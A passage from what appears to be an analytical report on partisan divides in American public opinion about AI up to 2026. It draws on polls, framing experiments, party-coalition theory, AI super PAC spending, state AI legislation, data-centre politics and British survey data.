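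Democrats' worry had also begun to rise before their leaders took up the subject. Most of the increase Pew measured had come by 2023, well before the surge in Democratic messages. Some politicians were probably following their voters. According to Otterbein and Thompson, Democratic hopefuls were scrambling in August 2026 to take advantage of an existing backlash. Several of them had previously welcomed data centres.

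However, the widest gaps appeared just after the clearest cues. YouGov's poll on the seriousness of AI's risks began four days after Trump's posts, and AP-NORC's poll on the pace of AI followed within a week. But the AI companies' warnings came in the same two weeks, so the gaps could have widened even if Trump had said nothing.

Republicans' changing views of AI are the best sign that some followed Trump. Their net favourability towards AI recovered between September and early October, while Trump was promoting it loudly. But favourability rose even more among men aged 55 and over, by 22 points, and it also rose among the public as a whole. The fall in Republican favourability in September also needs explaining, since Trump had supported AI all year. Alarming news may have made Republicans less favourable, and Trump's reassurance may then have made them more favourable again.

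Republicans had a clear cue on data centres and rejected it. Trump described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy", but in UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published the same day, Republicans opposed having a data centre in their own community by 52% to 18%. Even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed it by 42% to 25%. People who expect higher electricity bills have a reason to disagree with a politician they like, and they can judge a local building project for themselves. The dangers of advanced AI are much harder to see, so leaders may have more influence over opinion about them.

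### Are voters reacting to who holds power?

The main alternative explanation is that voters are judging the politicians in charge and have not taken a position on AI. Lenz's work is consistent with this, because he found that voters rarely choose politicians for their policies but do respond to their performance, such as their handling of the economy.

Two questions in the *Trump and AI* poll support the rival account. On the first, 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. By the formula given earlier, that 68-point gap gives an *r* of 0.68, slightly higher than for stricter gun laws. On the second, whether safety matters more than innovation, the same Democrats and Republicans were only seven points apart. If they had mainly been following their leaders' arguments, they should have been further apart on that question.

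Yet loyalty to the president does not fully explain the Republican answers. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump overall, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Discontent with his AI policy also predates the September posts. The UMass poll, released the day he made them, found that 57% of Americans thought he had handled AI poorly, up seven points since March.

Democrats' worry began to rise under Biden, so the rival account probably explains the change since Trump's return better than it explains the earlier rise. The election of a Democratic president would help to settle the question, because Democrats' worry should then fall if they are reacting to Trump and persist if they have adopted a party position on AI.

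## Do arguments about AI cut across left and right?

Some arguments about AI appeal to both sides, but by 2026 hardly any seemed to worry Republicans more than Democrats. Opposite reactions to different arguments were therefore unlikely to still be hiding a large left-right divide, though they may have hidden part of one a few years earlier.

### How opposite gaps can cancel out

Politicians can frame AI as a threat to jobs, children, privacy, the environment, fairness or human control, or as a race that the United States must win against China. Each frame might attract different people. For example, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, predicted that Republicans would oppose moderating AI content to reduce bias but be more willing to accept moderation for the sake of safety.

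Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans worry about AI when they think of it as a threat to jobs, and the percentages are reversed when they think of it as a threat to children. A pollster asks only whether AI worries them. If half of each party has jobs in mind and the other half has children in mind, 55% of each party will say yes. The poll will show no party gap, even though the parties differ by 10 points on each threat, in opposite directions.

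As long as both parties think of each frame equally often, the general gap is an average of the two separate gaps:

general gap = w1 × gap1 + w2 × gap2

w1 and w2 are the shares of people who have each frame in mind. In the example, the partisan gap is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If the news were full of layoffs and 80% of people thought about jobs, Democrats would be six points more worried than Republicans, even if nobody had changed their mind about jobs or children.

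The gap would also disappear if every Democrat thought about jobs and every Republican thought about children. Then 60% of each party would be worried, but about different things.

Partisan gaps can cancel out only if some frames worry Democrats more and others worry Republicans more. If every frame worries Democrats more, averaging the gaps can make the overall gap modest but not zero.

### Thirteen areas of life

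The table shows what share of each party expects AI to have a negative impact in each of the thirteen areas that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about in 2026, seven in the spring and six in the summer. The age gap is the share of adults under 30 who expect a negative impact minus the share of those aged 65 and over who do.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
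| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 | 32 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 | 19 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 | 16 |
| Household utility costs | 45% | 31% | 14 | 28 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 | 22 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 | 20 |
| Government services | 37% | 26% | 11 | 14 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 | 8 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 | 9 |
| Creative arts | 49% | 40% | 9 | 21 |
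| Competition with China | 47% | 40% | 7 | 9 |
| Mental health | 52% | 46% | 6 | 12 |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 | 16 |

Democrats were more negative than Republicans in all thirteen areas, although the three smallest gaps are within sampling error. By 2026, the party gap varied across frames more in size than in direction, which is strong evidence against the idea that left-wing and right-wing concerns about AI simply cancel out.

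Arguments about privacy and children's safety come closest to appealing to both sides, since clear majorities of both parties expected AI to do harm in these areas. Fear for jobs was noticeably more common among Democrats. In Annenberg's spring survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were also worried about losing their own job or having their hours cut. Still, some Republicans, such as Josh Hawley, warn about jobs too. In a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone showed voters Hawley's statement that AI works "against the working man", without naming him, and 44% agreed.

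In the summer survey, the parties were only five points apart on whether AI's overall impact on the country would be negative, a smaller gap than on any of the six areas in the same survey. If people had simply averaged those six areas, the overall gap would have been about 13 points. The smaller gap is hard to explain unless some differences between the parties cancel out. People may also have thought about medical research, where 57% of each party expected a positive impact, or about some danger not on Annenberg's list that worries Republicans more. But people don't necessarily average their expectations for each area. Someone who expects harm in most areas can still believe that good and bad will balance out, and about a third of each party chose that answer.

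Arguments about AI also cut across party by dividing the young from the old. The age gap was wider than the party gap in eleven of the thirteen areas, though this comparison somewhat overstates the role of age because it leaves out everyone between 30 and 64. Older people were also less likely to have an opinion. On the environment, for example, 23% of those aged 65 and over were unsure, compared with 5% of those under 30.

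### Did earlier data look different?

Surveys from 2021 offer more support for the idea that the parties' different concerns about AI cancel out. Republicans were then more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center (2022) reports that they were also more negative about the algorithms social media companies use to find false information. Seven in ten adults thought these algorithms were leading to the censorship of political views. Emphasizing censorship would probably have worried Republicans more, while emphasizing unfair treatment of minorities might have worried Democrats more.

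Republicans were also more worried than Democrats about government control. The same survey, Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, asked whether government would go too far or not far enough in regulating six technologies, including driverless cars and facial recognition by the police. Most Republicans were more concerned that it would go too far, and most Democrats that it would not go far enough. On robotic exoskeletons, which make workers stronger, 67% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats were more concerned about too much regulation. Someone who distrusted both AI and regulators could have either supported or opposed slowing AI down when asked.

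If these two attitudes were cancelling out, conservatives should have been less supportive of restrictions than liberals who saw the same amount of risk. But in a 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, conservatives were no less supportive of bans on advanced AI after accounting for perceived risk. Dislike of government may have reduced conservatives' support for a new federal agency, but there is no sign that it reduced their support for bans.

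By 2025 there was less evidence that some ways of framing AI risk worried conservatives more than liberals. That October, Travis M. looked at sixteen possible harms and found none that worried conservatives more. But gaps as small as those in the invented example give an *r* of only about 0.10, which that analysis would have treated as too weak to count.

EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, published results from 2025 that look similar to Annenberg's. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI would do more to hurt than help the environment (37% to 28%), the economy (38% to 32%) and themselves (30% to 23%). These gaps of six to nine points are smaller than most of Annenberg's. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't prove that the parties moved apart. But in 2025 Democrats were already more pessimistic on all three subjects,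 so the gaps didn't offset each other.

Asking people what they expect from AI can also hide a disagreement between left and right about how bad the expected outcome would be. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that more than four in ten Democrats and more than four in ten Republicans expected AI to widen the income gap. Yet conservatives in Travis M.'s survey were less concerned than liberals about inequality caused by AI.

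### The race with China

People who describe AI as a race can accept that it is dangerous and argue that losing to China would be worse. This argument appeals more to Republicans. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought the country was ahead of China.

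*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC survey that September put more weight on economic growth and competing with countries such as China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm.

Democrats care more about AI's environmental harm, which is a reason to slow AI, while Republicans care more about competition with China, which is a reason to keep going. Both differences make Democrats more willing than Republicans to slow AI, so the party gap on that question should widen as people think more about either issue.

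This account fits the September 2026 Politico poll that Goddard summarized. Respondents were split over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, and Trump's voters were keener to keep the lead. The poll sampled more than 2,000 adults, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives some of the results by 2024 vote.

| Politico, September 2026 | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap | r |
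|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 | 0.10 |
| Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 | 0.14 |
| Continue because of the potential benefits | 28% | 40% | 12 | 0.13 |

Harris voters preferred pausing to continuing by 30 points, while Trump voters preferred it by only four. Most of the 14-point gap in support for a pause may still come from how much danger people saw. If everyone who wanted a pause saw at least a moderate chance of disaster, then 83% of the Harris voters who saw such a chance wanted a pause, compared with 73% of the Trump voters who did. If those Trump voters had been as keen as their Harris counterparts, about 50% of all Trump voters would have supported a pause, rather than 44%. On this estimate, about eight points of the gap come from Harris voters seeing more danger, and six from those who saw it being more willing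 to support a pause. Competition with China or distrust of regulation could explain some of those six points.

The race with other countries matters more to people when a pollster makes them choose between slowing down and keeping the lead. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Democrats and liberals leaned more towards caution than Republicans and conservatives did, but a majority of each group chose it. People can support caution without accepting that the country will lose its lead as a result. Politico mentioned that loss directly in its question, and support for slowing down was much weaker.

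### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

Economic arguments about AI may interest voters most, since they care most about the economy. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect things such as prices, product quality and jobs. One question was whether AI would make workers better at their jobs or replace them.

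The researchers then used *latent class analysis*, a method for finding groups of people who give similar answers across a set of questions, without asking them which group they belong to. If people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect it to harm consumers, for instance, the method may place them together. In Converse's terms, it is a way to detect constraint among beliefs about AI.

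Borwein and colleagues found four groups, and PsyPost describes the two clearest. One expected AI to help workers and bring consumers lower prices and better products. The other expected companies to use AI to replace workers and save money, with consumers losing out too.

People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation, while those who were more hopeful preferred policies to help workers adapt, such as retraining. Both approaches can require substantial government involvement, so the choice between them doesn't closely follow the usual argument over the size of government. A conservative who wants to protect factory jobs and a socialist who distrusts technology companies could both support restrictions.

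Borwein and colleagues report that economic beliefs about AI already divided voters along party lines. This is evidence against the idea that worries about jobs simply cut across the parties, but their summary does not give the size of the division. With about 6,000 respondents, even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant. The study therefore shows that politicians have existing differences to work with, but they may be small.

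The groups may also change as people see what AI does to their own work. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a follow-up by Magistro, with four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months. These surveys should help show whether the economic groups come to align more closely with the parties.

### What happens when researchers change the argument?

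Polls show which arguments are associated with each party, but not whether hearing an argument changes anyone's mind. Researchers need an experiment that measures an argument's effect on each side separately to find out whether it cuts across left and right, and few have run one on AI risk.

Toscano and Stone came fairly close to testing this in an experiment. They told each voter about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions, and asked whether the position would make them more or less likely to support the candidate. The positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, and speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centres.

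Liability for harm to children attracted both Harris and Trump voters. The other two positions put Democrats off, while Republicans nationally were roughly neutral. Republicans disagreed about limiting state regulation. Those in the states where Trump did best turned against Republican candidates who supported such limits, while those in the most Democratic states favoured these candidates.

The Institute for Family Studies has campaigned against limits on state regulation, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Random assignment still makes the comparison between positions informative. But Toscano and Stone tested policies rather than different arguments for the same policy. Children's safety could be a popular subject without making people more supportive of restricting AI in general.

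In Liu and Moore (2025), participants read stories about LGBTQ+ rights or environmental protection, written with either a liberal or a conservative slant, in which an AI system had detected statistical signs of possible human prejudice. Their trust in the system and willingness to act on its findings depended partly on whether the story fitted their own political and moral beliefs, and also on how positive they were about AI in general. The same technology can therefore appeal to the left or the right depending on whose cause it seems to serve, though trusting an AI system's findings is different from worrying about the harm AI might do.

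Two larger experiments measured how arguments affect opinions about policy, but they provide less evidence about left and right. In the first, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's energy use, read about how AI could save energy in buildings, or read nothing. They measured opinions on scales from −100 to 100.

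The text about energy use made people 29 points more negative about AI's environmental impact and 11 points more negative about its impact on humanity. But it raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only five points, less than 3% of the scale's length. A frame can evidently change beliefs about its own subject much more than it changes support for regulation. Citing a scientist rather than a journalist made little difference. The party gap in Annenberg's surveys was widest on the environment, but Brodeur and colleagues' list of measures does not include party or ideology, so the experiment can't show whether Democrats reacted more strongly to the text.

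The second experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), was about jobs and the economy. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI, and the rest read none.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view.

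Arguments seemed to bring people's views closer together. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who had started out hopeful, and the optimistic one on people who had started out fearful. On many political issues, by contrast, people are quicker to accept arguments for what they already believe. Battiston and colleagues take their result as a sign that AI may not polarize the public the way earlier economic shocks did.

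That conclusion may be too strong. People who were already very pessimistic had little room to become more so, which alone would produce some of this pattern. The statements also came from no particular party, so nobody had a partisan reason to reject them. And even if hopeful and fearful people moved closer together, their remaining differences could still sort by left and right.

A smaller experiment may show whether economic concerns cut across cultural ones. For *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, the economist Siyu Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask a random third to think about an economic group they belonged to and another third to think about a cultural group, while the rest skipped this step. Everyone would then give their views on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divide $100 among four organizations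 working on AI's effects. If people who think about an economic group answer differently from those who think about a cultural one, opinion on AI may depend on which identity politicians appeal to.

Wang has not yet added results to the trial's registry entry, and the experiment may miss modest differences between groups. Wang calculates that it can reliably detect a difference in the exercise's effect on two identity groups only if that difference is about half a standard deviation or more. For comparison, the 21-point party gap on the environment in Annenberg's survey is about 0.42 standard deviations.

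## Why has AI not been absorbed into the party coalitions?

Both party coalitions include organised groups that disagree about AI, so neither party can commit to a position without upsetting some allies. AI companies and safety groups have also funded campaigns in both parties. By the end of 2026, the clearest division between Democrats and Republicans in Congress was over data centres, not over how dangerous AI is.

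### How new issues become party issues

In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Carmines and Stimson explain how an issue can come to divide the parties. Their main case is race. In the 1950s, southern Democrats defended segregation while many northern Democrats and many Republicans opposed it. As late as 1964, a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats voted for the Civil Rights Act in each chamber of Congress.

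On civil rights, politicians split by party first. Liberal northern Democrats gained Senate seats in 1958, and in 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act, for president. Activists followed, voters noticed that the parties differed, and over many years ordinary Democrats and Republicans moved apart too.

Carmines and Stimson consider race an unusual issue. The public loses interest in most new issues before they can change the parties. Others become *organic extensions*, meaning politicians argue about them along the lines of an existing party disagreement.

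In *A Theory of Political Parties*, Bawn and colleagues (2012) argue instead that organised groups play the leading role. They describe a party as an alliance of interest groups and activists who cooperate to nominate candidates. Each group gets what it wants most and puts up with the others' demands. Because most voters pay little attention, the groups have considerable freedom to choose what the party stands for.

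A party might unite a drivers' union that wants limits on self-driving trucks, technology donors who want no limits, teachers who want more money for schools, and environmentalists who want cleaner air. If the party promises limits, the donors may leave. The teachers and environmentalists don't care about trucks, but they would lose an ally, so they too would prefer the party to avoid the subject.

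Both theories therefore predict weak sorting on an issue that divides each alliance, because voters will hear politicians from their own party on both sides, or hear little at all. The theories differ on what could change this. For Carmines and Stimson, it could be ambitious politicians, especially on the losing side, who see an advantage in taking up the issue. For Bawn and colleagues, it could be a group that joins or leaves an alliance, or gains more control over its nominations.

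### Divisions on the right

Groups in the Republican coalition want conflicting things from AI policy. Technology investors want light regulation, and people who see AI as a contest with China want it developed quickly. Populists such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon distrust AI companies and worry about workers. Some social conservatives want more protection for children and families.

Some Republicans in state government want to keep their power to regulate AI. POLITICO's *Poll*, published in May 2026, describes several of these disputes. In Utah, the White House told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill written by one of them, Doug Fiefia. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and tried but failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". Blackburn fought another Republican senator, Ted Cruz, over the ten-year ban on state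 AI laws that he had pushed for, arguing that it would override Tennessee's protections for children and for musicians and other creators.

In the poll, people who had voted for Trump in 2024 split evenly on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, with 42% on each side. Only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out.

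POLITICO also compared Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement with those who don't. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% put safety and regulation first even if that meant China developed AI faster, while MAGA voters split 42% to 42%. MAGA voters were also less likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (42%, compared with 51% of other Trump voters).

MAGA voters were more relaxed about AI than other Trump voters, even though Bannon and other populist critics of AI have their following in the MAGA movement. This doesn't fit the idea of a populist base in revolt against technology investors. Loyalty to Trump may explain the difference, since 55% of MAGA voters and 43% of other Trump voters thought his administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead on AI.

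The dispute about state powers also seems to divide Republican officials more than Republican voters. When asked who should set the rules for AI, 59% of Trump voters chose the federal government and 24% chose the states. Harris voters answered similarly, at 51% and 27%. Few Trump voters seem to share the governors' strong support for state control, although a person can want federal rules without wanting to forbid state ones.

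### Divisions on the left

Unions and Democrats close to the technology industry have clashed over automation. In 2023 and 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed bills backed by the Teamsters union that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks. Data centres could also divide groups on the left, because construction unions gain work from projects that environmentalists have reason to oppose.

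Some progressives have campaigned against Democrats who benefit from AI money. In June 2026, the progressive group Demand Progress launched a website that tracks the candidates in either party supported by the industry's largest campaign fund (Prager, 2026). A separate tracker, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, lists Senator Mark Warner and Representatives Suzan DelBene and Ritchie Torres among the Democrats who received more than $100,000 from AI-industry donors. Such donations don't prove that a politician agrees with the industry, but Democrats can still argue over them.

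The most expensive fight took place in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that a group favouring light regulation spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while a group favouring stronger safeguards spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Because the two leading candidates held similar views on AI, we can't tell from the result whether Democratic voters sided with the industry or its critics.

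There is less evidence of division on the left than on the right. POLITICO reported Harris voters as a single group, so there is no comparable measure of how much they disagree among themselves. But possible Democratic presidential candidates avoided taking a position on Sanders's proposal to stop some AI development, which is what one would expect if their coalition were divided and they needed support from both sides.

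### Money for both parties

Much of the campaign money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. The main AI political networks set up separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Democratic arm | Republican arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light regulation and national rules that override state laws | Think Big | American Mission |
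| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values |
| Meta's committees | Meta | Fewer burdensome state laws | Making Our Tomorrow | Forge the Future |

Leading the Future gave each of its two arms $10 million in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Meta put $65 million into its own pair, Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money not be spent on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network.

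AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats across the whole campaign. The two largest networks concentrated on primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from official records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the contest over Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

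In Bawn and colleagues' theory, groups shape a party mainly by choosing its candidates, which explains the AI networks' interest in primaries. But in that theory a group normally does this within one party coalition, whereas the AI networks sought allies in both and often backed the likely winner. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. In Texas, where Republicans dominate, it had supported only Republicans by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

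The industry's donors were less even-handed when they gave to the parties themselves. Citation Needed counts $207 million in contributions from AI-industry sources to candidates, party committees and super PACs. Trump received $42 million, a fifth of the total. Among the largest recipients, Republican Party committees and allied congressional funds received about $13.3 million and their Democratic counterparts about $3.6 million.

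A similar tilt appeared in the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake was the model for the AI networks. Like them, Fairshake set out to support allies in both parties, but crypto super PACs spent $125.5 million boosting Republicans in 2026 and $45 million helping Democrats (White 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). An industry that funds both parties can still become attached to one of them.

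AI donors may have given mainly to Republicans only because Republicans were in power. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the next few years will show whether donors shift toward them. If donors keep giving mainly to Republicans, technology investors will look more like a permanent part of the Republican coalition.

Few voters know who paid for an advertisement, so this spending probably affected politicians more than public opinion. Republicans who wanted strict rules could hope for help from Public First, and Democrats who opposed them could hope for it from Leading the Future. This gave politicians in each party less reason to adopt a common position.

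### When state laws became party fights

In *How new issues become polarized*, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff studied how AI began to divide state legislators. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also traced how AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They looked for four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how legislators defined the problem, which policy tool they chose, which outside groups took part, and which existing policy area the bill fell into.

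When legislators were asked to choose between two statements about AI, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said its social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something innovators could easily address. They differed more over how to respond, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation to lighter oversight.

Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about uses of AI that related to older disputes. On police use, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. On autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. The parties differed less on personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, where the figures were 53% and 48%.

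The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even in a random sample of this size, a gap would have to reach roughly 18 points to exceed sampling error. The differences on police and weapons are much larger, but the survey could easily have missed moderate gaps on other questions. Legislators who answered may also have been more interested in AI than the 98% who did not.

The laws allow a closer look at what set off a partisan fight.

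| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open to inspection the software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants if AI will assess their video interviews, and get their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an interview | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
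| Colorado, 2022 | Restrict facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans split |

In Idaho, supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some opponents denied it. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then stressed instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The final version dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and it passed without opposition. In Illinois, by contrast, legislators from both parties first accepted a law about notice and consent, but some Republicans voted against an amendment about race two years later.

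The interest groups involved also mattered. Bail insurers helped draft the Idaho law because courts that relied on the software might release more defendants without bail. Republicans who listen to business therefore heard a business argument for regulation. In Colorado's debate on insurance, by contrast, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or sought major changes, and twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. The witnesses were each party's usual allies, and legislators voted along party lines.

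A year later Colorado's legislators considered facial recognition. Six academics testified for restrictions and only two industry witnesses against, while people connected with law enforcement disagreed. The bill covered schools as well as the police, so it did not fit neatly into the old argument about crime. Jacobson and the Schiffs call this kind of choice *subsystem shopping*, which means placing a new issue in whichever policy area offers the best chance of success.

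They conclude that agreement narrowed as AI became tied to issues already identified with one party or the other, lobbying became better organised, and legislators moved from soft measures to stronger ones. Illinois fits that sequence, but Colorado moved from a party-line vote to a more bipartisan one. The cases are therefore better evidence that a bill's subject affects partisanship than that partisanship grows over time. The cases also include only bills that passed, so any that failed because of a party fight are missing.

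*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that support for government regulation of AI rose between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT brought AI to public attention. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. This suggests that attention to a new issue can bring politicians closer together, at least until they have to choose between specific policies.

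### Data centres as a route into the coalitions

Data centres connect AI to issues on which the parties already have positions, such as energy, the environment and business subsidies. They could therefore bring AI into party politics as an extension of older arguments.

Politicians had split by party over data centres by the 2026 election. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour), based on votes and public statements. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security, the parties' averages were close. Averages can hide disagreement within a party, but these fit the idea that AI divides politicians by party where it overlaps with an older dispute.

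Democrats also had a strong electoral reason to take up the subject. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, far more than the AI super PACs spent on all their races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win other races.

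This strategy makes sense under Carmines and Stimson's theory, since the party out of power had found an issue on which many of the governing party's voters disagreed with their leaders. It is harder to say how many votes the strategy moved. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters, but many Republicans who kept their seats probably were too. We would have to compare boosters with sceptics in similar districts to know whether supporting AI hurt candidates.

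Republican politicians may move towards their voters on data centres, whereas on race voters gradually came to resemble their party's politicians. Most Republican voters already oppose having a data centre nearby. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Before the election, the Republican senator Jon Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. The bill failed and Husted lost, but other Republicans could try the same approach. If they do, the party gap on data centres may close before voters have sorted by party.

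Even if the parties keep fighting over data centres, they will not necessarily divide over AI risk. Someone can oppose a data centre because of its water use and have no view on whether AI might escape human control. In the congressional scorecard from November, the parties were far apart on data centres but close on AI safety, which suggests that politicians still treated the two subjects separately.

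### Company reputations

People might also come to see AI as partisan because they associate its makers with a party. The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known companies, offers some evidence. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also had growing gaps in the same direction.

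Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a partisan gap of only one point. That is surprising, because earlier in the year Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. This public dispute could have made Anthropic popular with Democrats and unpopular with Republicans, but perhaps few people followed it.

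The growing partisan gap in views of OpenAI is probably due in part to Trump's alliance with technology executives. It may also reflect a broader shift in party attitudes to AI, since 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats told the same pollster that their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The Washington Times exaggerates when it describes Democrats as having almost no favourable view of AI companies, given that more than a third of them had become more positive about the technology.

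A company's reputation doesn't reliably show how people see the dangers of its products. In the Axios Harris survey, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own careers or wages, a smaller gap than the one on OpenAI's reputation. People who trust AI companies may also hear warnings from them. Altman and Amodei both called for slower development in September 2026, so a Republican who admired OpenAI and a Democrat who admired Anthropic would have heard much the same message.

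## Do other countries and earlier technologies fit the explanations?

Polls from other countries are consistent with the main explanations but give little basis for choosing between them. The histories of climate change, COVID-19 and genetically modified food are more informative and suggest that signals from party leaders matter most. AI looked most like genetically modified food in 2023, but by late 2026 it looked more like climate change in the early years of its partisan divide.

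Judging by the figures from Ibrahim and colleagues, a weak left-right link on AI would be less surprising in most other countries than in the United States. Other countries are therefore most useful for showing whether the link can take a different form.

### Britain

In Britain, people on the left were already warier of AI than people on the right by 2025. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked about eight uses of AI for a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, *BSA 42*. They scored how beneficial and how worrying people found each use, then subtracted the second score from the first to get a net benefit between −3 and +3. The table compares the most left-wing third of people with the most right-wing third, and shows how many in each group worried that the technology would lead to job losses.

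| Use of AI | Net benefit, left | Net benefit, right | Job worries, left | Job worries, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who can get welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | 50% | 38% |
| Facial recognition by police | 0.8 | 1.5 | 46% | 37% |
| Judging loan applicants | −0.1 | 0.4 | 46% | 37% |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | 47% | 32% |
| Language models such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 48% | 37% |
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | not asked | not asked |
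| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 62% | 44% |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 60% | 47% |

Left and right differed most over the net benefit of AI in welfare and policing, which they argued about long before AI. They differed little over language models, the subject of most warnings about advanced AI. But people on the left worried more about jobs, whatever the use.

After Sippy and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, right-wing people were still more positive about each of the eight uses of AI except driverless cars. But the link was weak, as politics and all the other traits together explained 4% of the variance in views of language models. Across the eight uses, the figure ranged from 1% for mental health chatbots to 16% for facial recognition.

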